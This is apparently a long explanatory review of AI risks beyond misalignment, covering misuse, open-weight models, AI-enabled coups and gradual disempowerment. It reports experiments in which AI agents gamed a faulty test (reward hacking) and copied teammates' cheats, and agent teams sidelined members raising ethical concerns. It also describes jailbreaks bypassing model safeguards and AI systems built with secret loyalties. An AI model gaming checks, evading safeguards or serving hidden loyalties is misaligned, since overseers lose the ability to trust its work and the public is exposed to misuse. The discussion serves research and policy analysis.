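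Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares a person's present goals and keeps them even if the person's goals change, while a dynamically aligned system changes its goals to match. Dynamic alignment is more useful to someone planning misuse, who can revise the plan along the way. A statically aligned system may become misaligned as soon as the person wants something new. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces.

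They do not think the tradeoff is inevitable. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that it follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. They reply that this depends on whom the system is aligned with. They also suggest designs that might reduce the danger of takeover without helping malicious operators, such as systems with goals strictly limited in time and scope. They add that even an unavoidable tradeoff would not be a sufficient reason to give up on alignment, because misuse risk might rise much less than misalignment risk falls.

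### Whose intentions the system follows

The effect on misuse changes with the person or group that the system serves:

- **The user:** A system aligned with each user in turn would serve the extortionist as willingly as the hospital's own security staff, so misuse would rise. Companies have a commercial reason to move in this direction, because customers pay more for a system that does what they ask.
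- **The developer:** A system that puts the developer's rules above the user's wishes can refuse the extortionist. Misuse by customers falls if the refusals hold. But the developer gains a powerful and loyal system, as does anyone who steals it or can coerce the developer's staff.
- **Everyone whose interests matter morally:** A system aligned with this whole group would leave nobody out, so no faction could use it against the rest while it kept those goals. Misuse should fall.

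Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that developers who align an AI system with everyone could later use the same techniques to replace its goals with their own. They therefore expect more misuse in practice than the abstract idea of such alignment would suggest.

Developers train today's commercial models to help users within limits the developers set. How this training affects misuse depends heavily on how well those limits hold.

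### Verdicts on particular techniques

Most alignment training relies on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model to give answers people prefer. A variant called constitutional AI gets the comparisons from another AI model. Developers usually aim for a system that is helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to pass on dangerous information. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users often find prompts that get round it, and a little further training can undo it. They also note that the creators of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method could make pernicious systems easier to train.

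In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, and strengthen it while the model runs. They could just as easily weaken it. This requires access to the model's internals, so for a closed model the main danger comes from the developer or someone who steals the model. Anyone with the skill can alter a downloadable model this way.

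Corrigibility, a common goal in AI safety, means that a system lets people correct it. This would help a developer who discovered a mistake in the system's goals, but it would also let whoever controls the system give it worse goals. Researchers usually treat a system's attempts to protect its goals from change as a warning sign of takeover, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that this behavior might make some forms of misuse harder.

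They are more hopeful about two other lines of research:

- **Robustness** aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs. If it succeeded, users could no longer trick a model out of its refusals. Since it does not give anyone a new way to choose the system's goals, it has no equally direct route to misuse. It could, however, make badly chosen goals harder to correct.
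- **AI control** assumes that a system might be hostile and limits the damage it can do. Developers could extend this approach to misuse by keeping track of who uses which system and how.

These verdicts are judgements about plausibility. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung did not measure how much any technique changes the rate of misuse, and they call the question necessarily speculative. The evidence is strongest for the claim that people can bypass or remove a model's refusals. It is weaker for the claim that better alignment would lead to more catastrophes. That outcome also depends on what malicious people would attempt and who would stop them.

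They found far less conflict between reducing misuse and reducing misalignment when they considered social measures. Slower competition, independent risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm would plausibly reduce both. They take this as a reason to give such measures more weight relative to narrow technical ones.

### Nielsen's argument about dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or rogue machines wield it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which also covers technologies that are expensive and hard to make.

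If such a recipe exists, a system that understands nature deeply enough to find new medicines might also find the recipe. Nielsen compares this to quantum mechanics, which helped produce modern materials and molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might quickly discover something that people would have needed centuries to find, and it would reduce the skill needed to use the discovery. Nielsen's example of a group that might want such a recipe is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about an apocalypse in the 1990s. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some scientifically trained, but its attacks had limited success. An AI system could give a similar group the competence that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

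A well-aligned system might refuse to help such a group. Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable because people agree much more easily on building a system that understands the world than on which truths it should withhold. Armies and open-source developers will set different limits from consumer companies, and removing a model's safeguards is cheap. Like Critch, he also thinks alignment work brings powerful AI closer. RLHF made chatbots polite enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build more capable systems.

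Nielsen discusses what he calls "the best skeptical response" to his scenario. Even if a model helped the cult with its plans, society could still control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and investigate the group, with advanced AI to help. People have dealt with most dangerous inventions this way, by responding to problems as they arose. Nielsen replies that this works only when institutions can keep up, and superintelligence may advance too quickly for them.

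Nielsen's own example of fire both supports and weakens his argument. Anyone can start a fire for free, and it may cause billions of dollars in damage. In 2014 the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion. Yet people live with fire because they have built defences against it over thousands of years. So a cheap means of destruction need not be ruinous if defenders have time to prepare, and Nielsen's argument is strongest if AI gives them very little time.

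Steven Byrnes raised a different objection, that alignment would be the goal after all if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of safety, and that companies will pay for it anyway, so an additional researcher can do more good elsewhere. This may be sound career advice, but it doesn't address how much risk a finished solution would remove. An aligned system that dominated the world might be able to stop anyone else from using a recipe for ruin. If many people have powerful systems of their own, alignment offers much less protection.

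Nielsen admits that this debate still relies partly on toy models and that he cannot prove the world is vulnerable. An acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely that it is.

### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Nielsen that a model's refusals are weak protection, but they expect much more from other defences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or an attempt to steal passwords. In an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they noted that this kind of misuse does not require anyone to get round the model's alignment.

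A developer could give the model more information about each user so that it could judge their intentions. But the model would have access to a lot of personal data, which attackers might try to extract. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the main defences outside the model, where attacks are carried out. Against fraudulent email, these include filters, safer browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for the materials needed to make them. They still see some value in alignment because it can deter casual attackers.

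Their point about missing context is weaker for requests that are dangerous in almost any setting. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for a virus that could cause a pandemic, so a model can refuse without inconveniencing many honest users. The refusal may not hold against a determined person, but screening orders would help regardless of which model that person used.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI helps defenders. The hospital could have an agent find and repair flaws in its own systems before the extortionist found them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they cite the precedent of automated tools that have for years found software flaws at a scale no person could match. These tools were free for anyone to use, including attackers, and became a core part of defence. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless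 expect a difficult transition. They see a real risk to hospitals, schools and power grids because many have poor defences, and they describe the US government's record of investing in such protection as underwhelming.

Events in October 2026 gave their view an early test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who specialises in open models, described a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He thought that more people were now working to repair the internet's software, and he took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. But a repair protects people only once they have installed it, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a report from the same month in which a downloadable model could exploit some flaws before users received the update that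 fixed them.

### Downloadable models

If one developer trains its model to refuse to help with attacks, the extortionist can also switch to another capable model that does not refuse. Safeguards at 80 percent of developers might therefore prevent much less than 80 percent of misuse. By contrast, a developer that solves misalignment in its own systems removes its own share of that risk.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be larger, because companies may have reached those scores earlier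 with private models.

In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Epoch AI's figure differs from Raschka's partly because Epoch AI measured cybersecurity skill and Raschka measured general ability.

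One company's restrictions on a model can lose their effect within months if another company releases a similar model without them. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a model with similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Zhipu AI, but a US government centre had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model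 for cyberattacks.

Developers of open models can take precautions too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had deliberately reduced its model's ability to attack software before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the reduction lasts when other people train the model further, it protects better than a refusal, because there is less dangerous ability to unlock. But it depends on each developer making the same choice, and it removes some of the help that Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have.

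A safeguard at one leading company therefore mostly delays misuse and gives defenders time to prepare. Five months was enough for defenders to find thousands of flaws. If nobody uses the time to strengthen defences, the same attack becomes possible a few months later.

### Seizure of power by those who control AI

The developer may also misuse the system, a case that DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this case in detail in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI more capable than top human experts could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. According to Forethought's summary of the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

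Even dictators now need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can refuse to carry out an order. Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, such as military robots that pass their security tests.
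- A few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons development or cyberattacks.

Better alignment with the leader would make the openly loyal AI workforce more dependable. An independent auditor with a reliable method of exposing hidden aims could discover a secret loyalty, but the method would not help the public if the plotter ran the audit and kept the result private. It also would not flag a system that openly obeyed a president who had decided to ignore an election.

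Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They want governments to supervise these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Most of these measures concern who has access to AI and who can check on whom. A technical advance would directly help mainly with the audits.

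Some of the measures conflict with efforts to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. Restricting a model to a few trusted people makes it harder for the extortionist to get, but concentrates power in those people. Releasing the weights spreads that power but removes most control over who uses the model. Sharing systems with several parties, as Davidson and colleagues propose, falls between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar conflict in policies for containing superintelligence. They think these policies would concentrate power and so worsen the dangers they worry about most.

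One reader of *AI-enabled coups* remarked that if someone used AI to take over a country and the AI handed over the power, alignment would seem to be working. The reader also thought that an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, since the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them. A plotter who understood this danger might hold back, but reliable alignment would remove that reason for caution.

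## Structural harm among AI systems that are each aligned

Structural risk would remain even if every AI system did what its operator intended and no operator wanted to seize power or kill anyone, because it comes from the way many actors affect one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this risk could end in an existential catastrophe even if no AI system ever turned against its operator. David Krueger, the critic of the "accident vs. misuse" division, is a co-author.

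Gradual disempowerment means that people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, until they cannot get it back. They might stay alive and even live comfortably, but they would no longer decide where society was heading. The argument has roughly six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
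3. AI will take over more and more of that work and thought, and competition will reward whoever hands it over fastest.
4. Institutions that need people less will respond to them less.
5. A loss of influence in one area weakens people in the others. For example, those with little money have less say in politics.
6. The loss could become permanent.

### Competition that rewards replacing people

In an online discussion of the argument, one participant imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. The first employs one person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each, while the second employs ten AI workers. If an AI worker does as much as a person, the first company gets the output of six workers and the second gets that of ten. Investors prefer the second company, which can cut its prices until the first goes bankrupt. An owner who wants to keep human employees may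 therefore lose the company, and a different owner would face the same choice.

The same pressure applies to decisions. A board that takes a week to discuss a plan is at a disadvantage to a rival whose AI decides in seconds. Better alignment may add to this pressure, because owners who trust their AI to do what they intend have less reason to pay someone to check it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as taxing AI revenue and requiring that humans make certain important decisions. A country that adopted them on its own would risk falling behind others, so the remedies probably need wide agreement.

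The example of the two companies shows how people could lose their jobs, but not how they could lose control. The second company still has human owners, who collect its profits and can tell its AI workers what to do. Gradual disempowerment would follow only if those owners lost their influence too, or if almost everyone else permanently lost theirs.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments now need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens more easily than a state that depends on their income tax. If AI systems also did the work of officials and soldiers, citizens would have little left to withhold. This would weaken the check on rulers that *AI-enabled coups* describes, without anyone plotting to remove it.

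Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, is sceptical of the argument and thinks its convincing versions involve either misaligned AI or power passing to a small group. In his view, people could own shares in the automated economy and have AI invest for them, and states could tax AI income and pay it out to citizens. A defender of the argument replied that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who can still work will not starve if they lose their savings, but a person who lives entirely on dividends or state payments might starve if those stopped.

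People might also keep formal powers that no longer give them real control. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* gave the example of Britain's tax authority, which descends from customs bodies of around the 13th century. It still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king now has hardly any say in how the government spends it. A critic replied that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought and beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he defied Parliament. The example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing the power that came with them, but it is poor evidence that powerful people give up control without noticing or fighting back.

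*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) broadens this objection, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements and organised resistance. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could set off serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. This is plausible, but resistance would have to come early, because workers can't put pressure on employers by striking once AI has replaced them.

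People can also depend on AI without losing control to it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and the rules. Shareholders, for instance, can dismiss the chief executive who runs their company. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose every realistic way of taking decisions back.

### Whether owners would give up control

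One critic argued that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential threat if each AI system were aligned with a particular person. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, so they would reject any arrangement that took it away. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because each would be protecting their own position.

A co-author of the paper answered that leaders have less control than this suggests, even now. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they nominally lead, and developers may align AI with those institutions instead of with any individual. A ministry's AI might then protect the ministry's budget and authority no matter who the minister was. Aligning all government AI with the president personally would avoid this problem, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

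Another defender illustrated the effect of competition with two teams of people and AI systems. Each team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, but one adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The defender expected that if only the more powerful team survived, it would be the one without the condition, and its people would no longer be in charge.

The critic replied that the condition would handicap the careful team very little if alignment were solved. The team's AI could compete just as hard, let people decide how to use the winnings, and set aside a tiny share of resources to keep people alive. Feeding everyone takes about 1 percent of the world's output today. If the teams were otherwise evenly matched, the careful team would win almost half the time.

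If alignment were not solved, the careful team would have to spend time on it. The critic supposed that a month's delay would give this team a 50 percent chance of solving alignment, and that its starting position was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. The team would still be ahead after the delay only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens one time in three. Its chance of winning with its people in charge would then be 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six.

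In this example, solving alignment raises the chance that people stay in charge from one in six to nearly one in two. The critic and the defender mainly disagree about how long the careful team is at a disadvantage. The critic thinks alignment sets it back roughly once, while the defender thinks keeping people in charge slows it down for as long as the competition continues. Even with the critic's figures, the other team wins about half the time, because the example gives it half the starting power. In reality, far fewer people may be willing to let AI hold power for its own sake.

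The critic's argument also applies only to people who start with power. The critic conceded that the typical person should not find it reassuring, and another participant then summed up the outcome as most people losing control while a few kept it. Solving alignment might prevent all of humanity from being disempowered but still leave nearly everyone dependent on a few owners. If that dependence were permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe.

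In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a better-behaved aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He also suggests that people may be able to deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a takeover or coup might go unnoticed until it was too late to stop. This is a good reason to work on takeovers and coups first, but it is less reassuring if the gradual problem is that people slowly lose their ability to respond.

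### Critch's industrial dehumanisation

Andrew Critch, who argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, describes a version of gradual disempowerment, which he calls industrial dehumanisation, that ends in human extinction. He considers it more likely than an early loss of control. In his scenario, people have survived the arrival of AGI and the systems obey them. Companies then automate one industry after another, until the automated industries can supply one another with everything they need and the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. Industries that serve people, such as farming and healthcare, shrink, and everyone dies from pollution, exhausted resources or war.

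Critch expects this to happen because between 1 and 10 percent of people will tolerate it. He calls their attitude successionism, meaning they accept machines as humanity's successors even if humans die out as a result. These people gain power as the automated economy grows, until it replaces them as well. They may have quite different motives, and can work together without revealing them.

Obedience does not prevent this outcome, since some of the people giving the orders do not mind if humanity dies out. An AI system that builds another automated factory for such an owner is doing what the owner wants. Critch is glad that researchers are working on obedience, which he thinks addresses much of the danger of an early loss of control. For the later danger, he wants countries to agree to permanently protect industries that serve people, much as a trade association protects its members. This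 is partly why he works on healthcare technology.

One reader asked how people could maintain such protection without any economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they could not, and that people must keep some power over machines to survive. His remedy therefore has to start well before the economy can run without people.

The same reader doubted that industrial dehumanisation would have time to kill anyone. Technology advanced enough to replace the whole human economy would probably also make attacks much easier than defence, so someone might use it to kill everyone, deliberately or by accident, long before the economy did. Critch agreed that if humanity died out by 2035, an early loss of control would be the most likely cause, but in his scenario the last deaths could come as late as 2050. The objection makes his scenario less likely but does little to support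 the single-solution claim, because the reader was already assuming that people had more or less solved the problem of controlling AI. The faster danger would therefore be one that obedient systems had failed to prevent.

A different reader pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. This is a more serious problem for Critch, because the minority in his argument must become powerful enough to overrule everyone else. His evidence that such a minority exists is his impression, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. AI developers are an unusual group, and what someone says in conversation is weak evidence of what they would do.

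Still, the majority would have to recognise the danger in time. The reader thought that the hard part would be agreeing that humanity was heading for extinction and on which policies would stop it. No single factory would cause extinction, and each would have customers and investors who wanted it built.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers can test whether AI agents behave worse in groups, although they cannot run an experiment on an economy without people. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents built on the same model. Most of the team works at Anthropic.

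In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy advising a business. The team based these on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, so the clients' goals could lead the agents to suggest something harmful. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more readers. The other chose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

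With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. For the consultancy tasks, these criteria came from the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. They sometimes got a perfect ethics score by refusing the job, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals also judged those from organisations to be less ethical.

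Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' messages. First, a manager agent split each job into parts, so an agent assigned to project revenue considered revenue but not the people the plan might hurt. Second, when some agents raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored those agents and then stopped including them in messages. A single agent working alone had to consider the whole plan, and no other agents could exclude it.

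The organisations did, however, give the client more of what it had asked for. They were arguably better aligned with the client's request and worse aligned with the developer's principles, so whether they were "less aligned" depends on whose intentions count.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how bad behaviour spreads from one agent to another. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. Some agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

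The table gives results from several of these experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
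| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

An accepted cheat might have spread because agents took the "accepted" label as permission, or because they learned from the cheat how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Both probably played a part, since changing only the label to "rejected" reduced copying, but most agents in those experiments still copied the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

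Neither study began with perfectly aligned agents. Some of Vaid's agents cheated when they worked alone, and a third of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat. The single agents in the study by Shen and colleagues also gave some unethical advice. The two studies therefore show how groups can magnify faults that their members already have.

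Some results suggest that improving individual agents can fix the group. When Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained as large in the news task. They found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model much more willing than an OpenAI model to copy cheats, so this result may not hold in other settings.

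The experiments still give developers a good reason to test groups as well as single agents. An agent that cheats 7 percent of the time when tested alone may cheat almost every time once deployed, if another agent in its group has cheated without being caught. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. This would make the group safer without changing the model.

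### Whether alignment carries over to groups

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann argues that aligning each AI agent in a group does not guarantee that the group is aligned. If researchers proved that each agent was aligned but still had to check the group, their proof would not have guaranteed the group's behaviour. They could then try to align the group, but the same problem would return when it dealt with other groups, people and institutions. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues among other studies, but acknowledges that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

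Großmann's other examples do not need a badly behaved agent. A police force might use software to decide where to send officers, based on recorded crime. Officers record more crime in the places they patrol, so the software sends more of them there, and the records become increasingly skewed toward those places. This can happen even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. An AI assistant that helps someone file a complaint with a public office is useful, but the office may be unable to cope if assistants make it easy for everyone to file hundreds. These harms are much smaller than an existential catastrophe, but they show how systems that do what their users ask can still cause harm.

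Großmann warns against making it true by definition that a properly aligned agent would foresee collective harm and avoid it. If people call an agent misaligned whenever its actions contribute to a bad outcome, aligned agents can never cause collective harm, but nobody can tell in advance which agents are aligned. Großmann would instead set the alignment target beforehand and judge an agent by what it could have known when it acted. For example, an agent that helps a company design a medicine cannot know that a disease discovered years later will exploit the same interaction between proteins.

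This answers the reply only for harms that nobody could have foreseen. A capable agent could notice that the police records were becoming skewed, and a police force that wanted accurate records would welcome the warning. The reply is therefore convincing when the operator wants to avoid the harm and can do so alone, but it is much weaker when operators compete, as an invented example illustrates.

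Suppose that 100 companies are each deciding whether to replace their last employees with AI. Doing so earns a company $5 million but causes $20 million of harm, which falls equally on the owners of all 100 companies. Each company's owners bear only $200,000 of the harm from their own decision, so they gain $4.8 million from it. If all 100 companies do it, each company's owners gain $5 million and bear $20 million of harm, a net loss of $15 million. If one company holds back while the other 99 go ahead, its owners lose $19.8 million.

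An agent aligned with one company could foresee all of this and still recommend replacing the employees, because the company would lose more if it alone held back. In a similar case from the discussion of gradual disempowerment, an aligned AI tells its owner that it can build a more powerful successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner who is afraid of losing may tell it to go ahead despite the warning.

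An agent aligned with all the owners would refuse to replace the employees, since each replacement does four times as much harm as good. But the company that used this agent would lose more than any of its rivals, and its owners would be tempted to switch to an agent that served only them. Each company would be $15 million better off if all 100 kept their employees than if all replaced them. To hold back together, the companies would need an agreement that each trusted the others to keep, which their agents might help them negotiate.

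## Whether aligned AI would solve the remaining problems

The 100 companies could ask their AI agents to draft an agreement to keep their employees, and then to check that every company followed it. Defenders of the single-solution claim expect aligned AI to give similar help with misuse and structural risk. People could use it to stop terrorists, coups and arms races, so a solution to alignment would not have to stop them directly.

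In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe, and dispute part of, the argument that alignment is the only problem anyone needs to work on in advance. According to this argument, if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems will no longer matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve them.

Aligned AI will prevent a particular catastrophe only if its help meets four conditions:

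1. It arrives before the danger does.
2. It reaches the people who need it.
3. Those who control the AI want the problem solved.
4. People act on the advice.

### One system that prevents later catastrophes

The boldest defence relies on a single system powerful enough to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that humanity will probably have to face the risk of superintelligence eventually, so the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. He feared that people would use nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, in war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could remove that danger, whereas humanity would have to survive both risks if nanotechnology came first.

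Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then 10 percent if superintelligence comes first and 19 percent if nanotechnology does. Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed safest. But haste and care may conflict. If hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence to 30 percent, facing nanotechnology first and taking the extra time would be safer.

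This defence describes the kind of world that Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton. It is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can block any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. It could also hold the 100 companies to their agreement.

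A singleton can act without waiting for others to receive its help or take its advice, so the second and fourth conditions matter little. Timing still matters, because governments that saw such a system coming might steal it, threaten its makers or go to war over it. The condition about its controllers is harder to meet. Bostrom warned in 2003 that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only a small group. In 2005 he added that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run country today may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them or copy their reforms. A singleton would have no neighbours to compete with or learn from, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

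This concentration of power also makes the singleton effective against accidents, because it can stop rival developers from building unsafe systems. In the invented example of 1,000 futures, 28 misalignment catastrophes remain after the solution, and developers who do not use it cause 20 of them. A benevolent singleton that arrived early enough could prevent those 20 and every catastrophe from misuse or structural causes. Eight of the original 200 catastrophes would remain, a coverage of 96 percent.

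The other 992 futures would then depend on whoever controlled the singleton. If it became a permanent tyranny in 92 of them, or about 9 percent, coverage would fall to half. If it did so in 128, or about 13 percent, the singleton would do no better than the solution without it. Anyone who relies on this defence therefore has to be more than 90 percent sure that a power nobody can remove will stay benevolent. A system aligned with everyone might justify that confidence, if its developers chose to build one.

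Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expresses the hope more modestly. Aligned superintelligence could advise on world-scale decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Bostrom also calculates that people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, might have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence would therefore raise their life expectancy even if it had almost a 97 percent chance of killing everyone at once, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42. But this gain comes from curing ageing and disease, so someone could accept the calculation and still think that superintelligence would do little to prevent other existential catastrophes.

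### Many aligned systems

In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith thinks looking for one dramatic act that saves the world can mislead people about what safety requires. A very large number of smaller improvements, made by many people and AI systems, could achieve the same result. He wants AI labour to strengthen three abilities: developing more capable AI safely, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back its development when necessary. AI systems could do alignment research, fix insecure software, watch for rogue systems, make forecasts and help rivals negotiate.

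Carlsmith is writing about misaligned AI and does not claim that this would solve misuse or structural harm, though some of the work would help with all three. A faster way to make vaccines, for instance, protects people from an engineered virus whether a terrorist or a rogue AI releases it. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea to existential risk in general. Two governments could give confidential information to an AI negotiator that looks for a deal both would accept. An AI arms inspector could check that they kept the deal without revealing military secrets. Other systems could screen orders for genetic material and detect outbreaks early enough to contain them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI negotiators could be made to forget everything they heard except the terms of the deal.

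This help might not come in time. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up research that makes AI more capable still. In the other, it speeds up safety work, which lets people use the next generation of AI safely. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can transform safety work but cannot yet disempower humanity. He doubts that people can count on reaching one or staying there for long.

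Some of Carlsmith's worries about the plan would largely disappear if researchers had already solved alignment. AI systems would not sabotage safety work, and people could use very capable systems without fearing a takeover. His practical worries would remain. The skills needed for safety work may arrive later than those needed to speed up AI development, there may be too little time to use them, and companies may prefer to spend their computing power on something else. One critic denies that the safety loop is comparable to the capabilities loop, because they see no reason to think that AI is as useful for safety as for capabilities, or that companies' incentives will make it so.

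Forethought argues that people can change when particular tools arrive by collecting training data, building performance tests or preparing institutions to adopt them. Companies will develop the most profitable tools quickly anyway, so extra effort may speed those up by only weeks or months, but it might bring less profitable tools years earlier. Even a small gain could be decisive, because a system that screens orders for dangerous genes is much more useful if it is running three months before AI can help design a virus than three months after. Lukas Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, supports speeding up such tools for this reason, and thinks it unclear whether AI will by default be able to analyse these problems before it has the capabilities that cause them.

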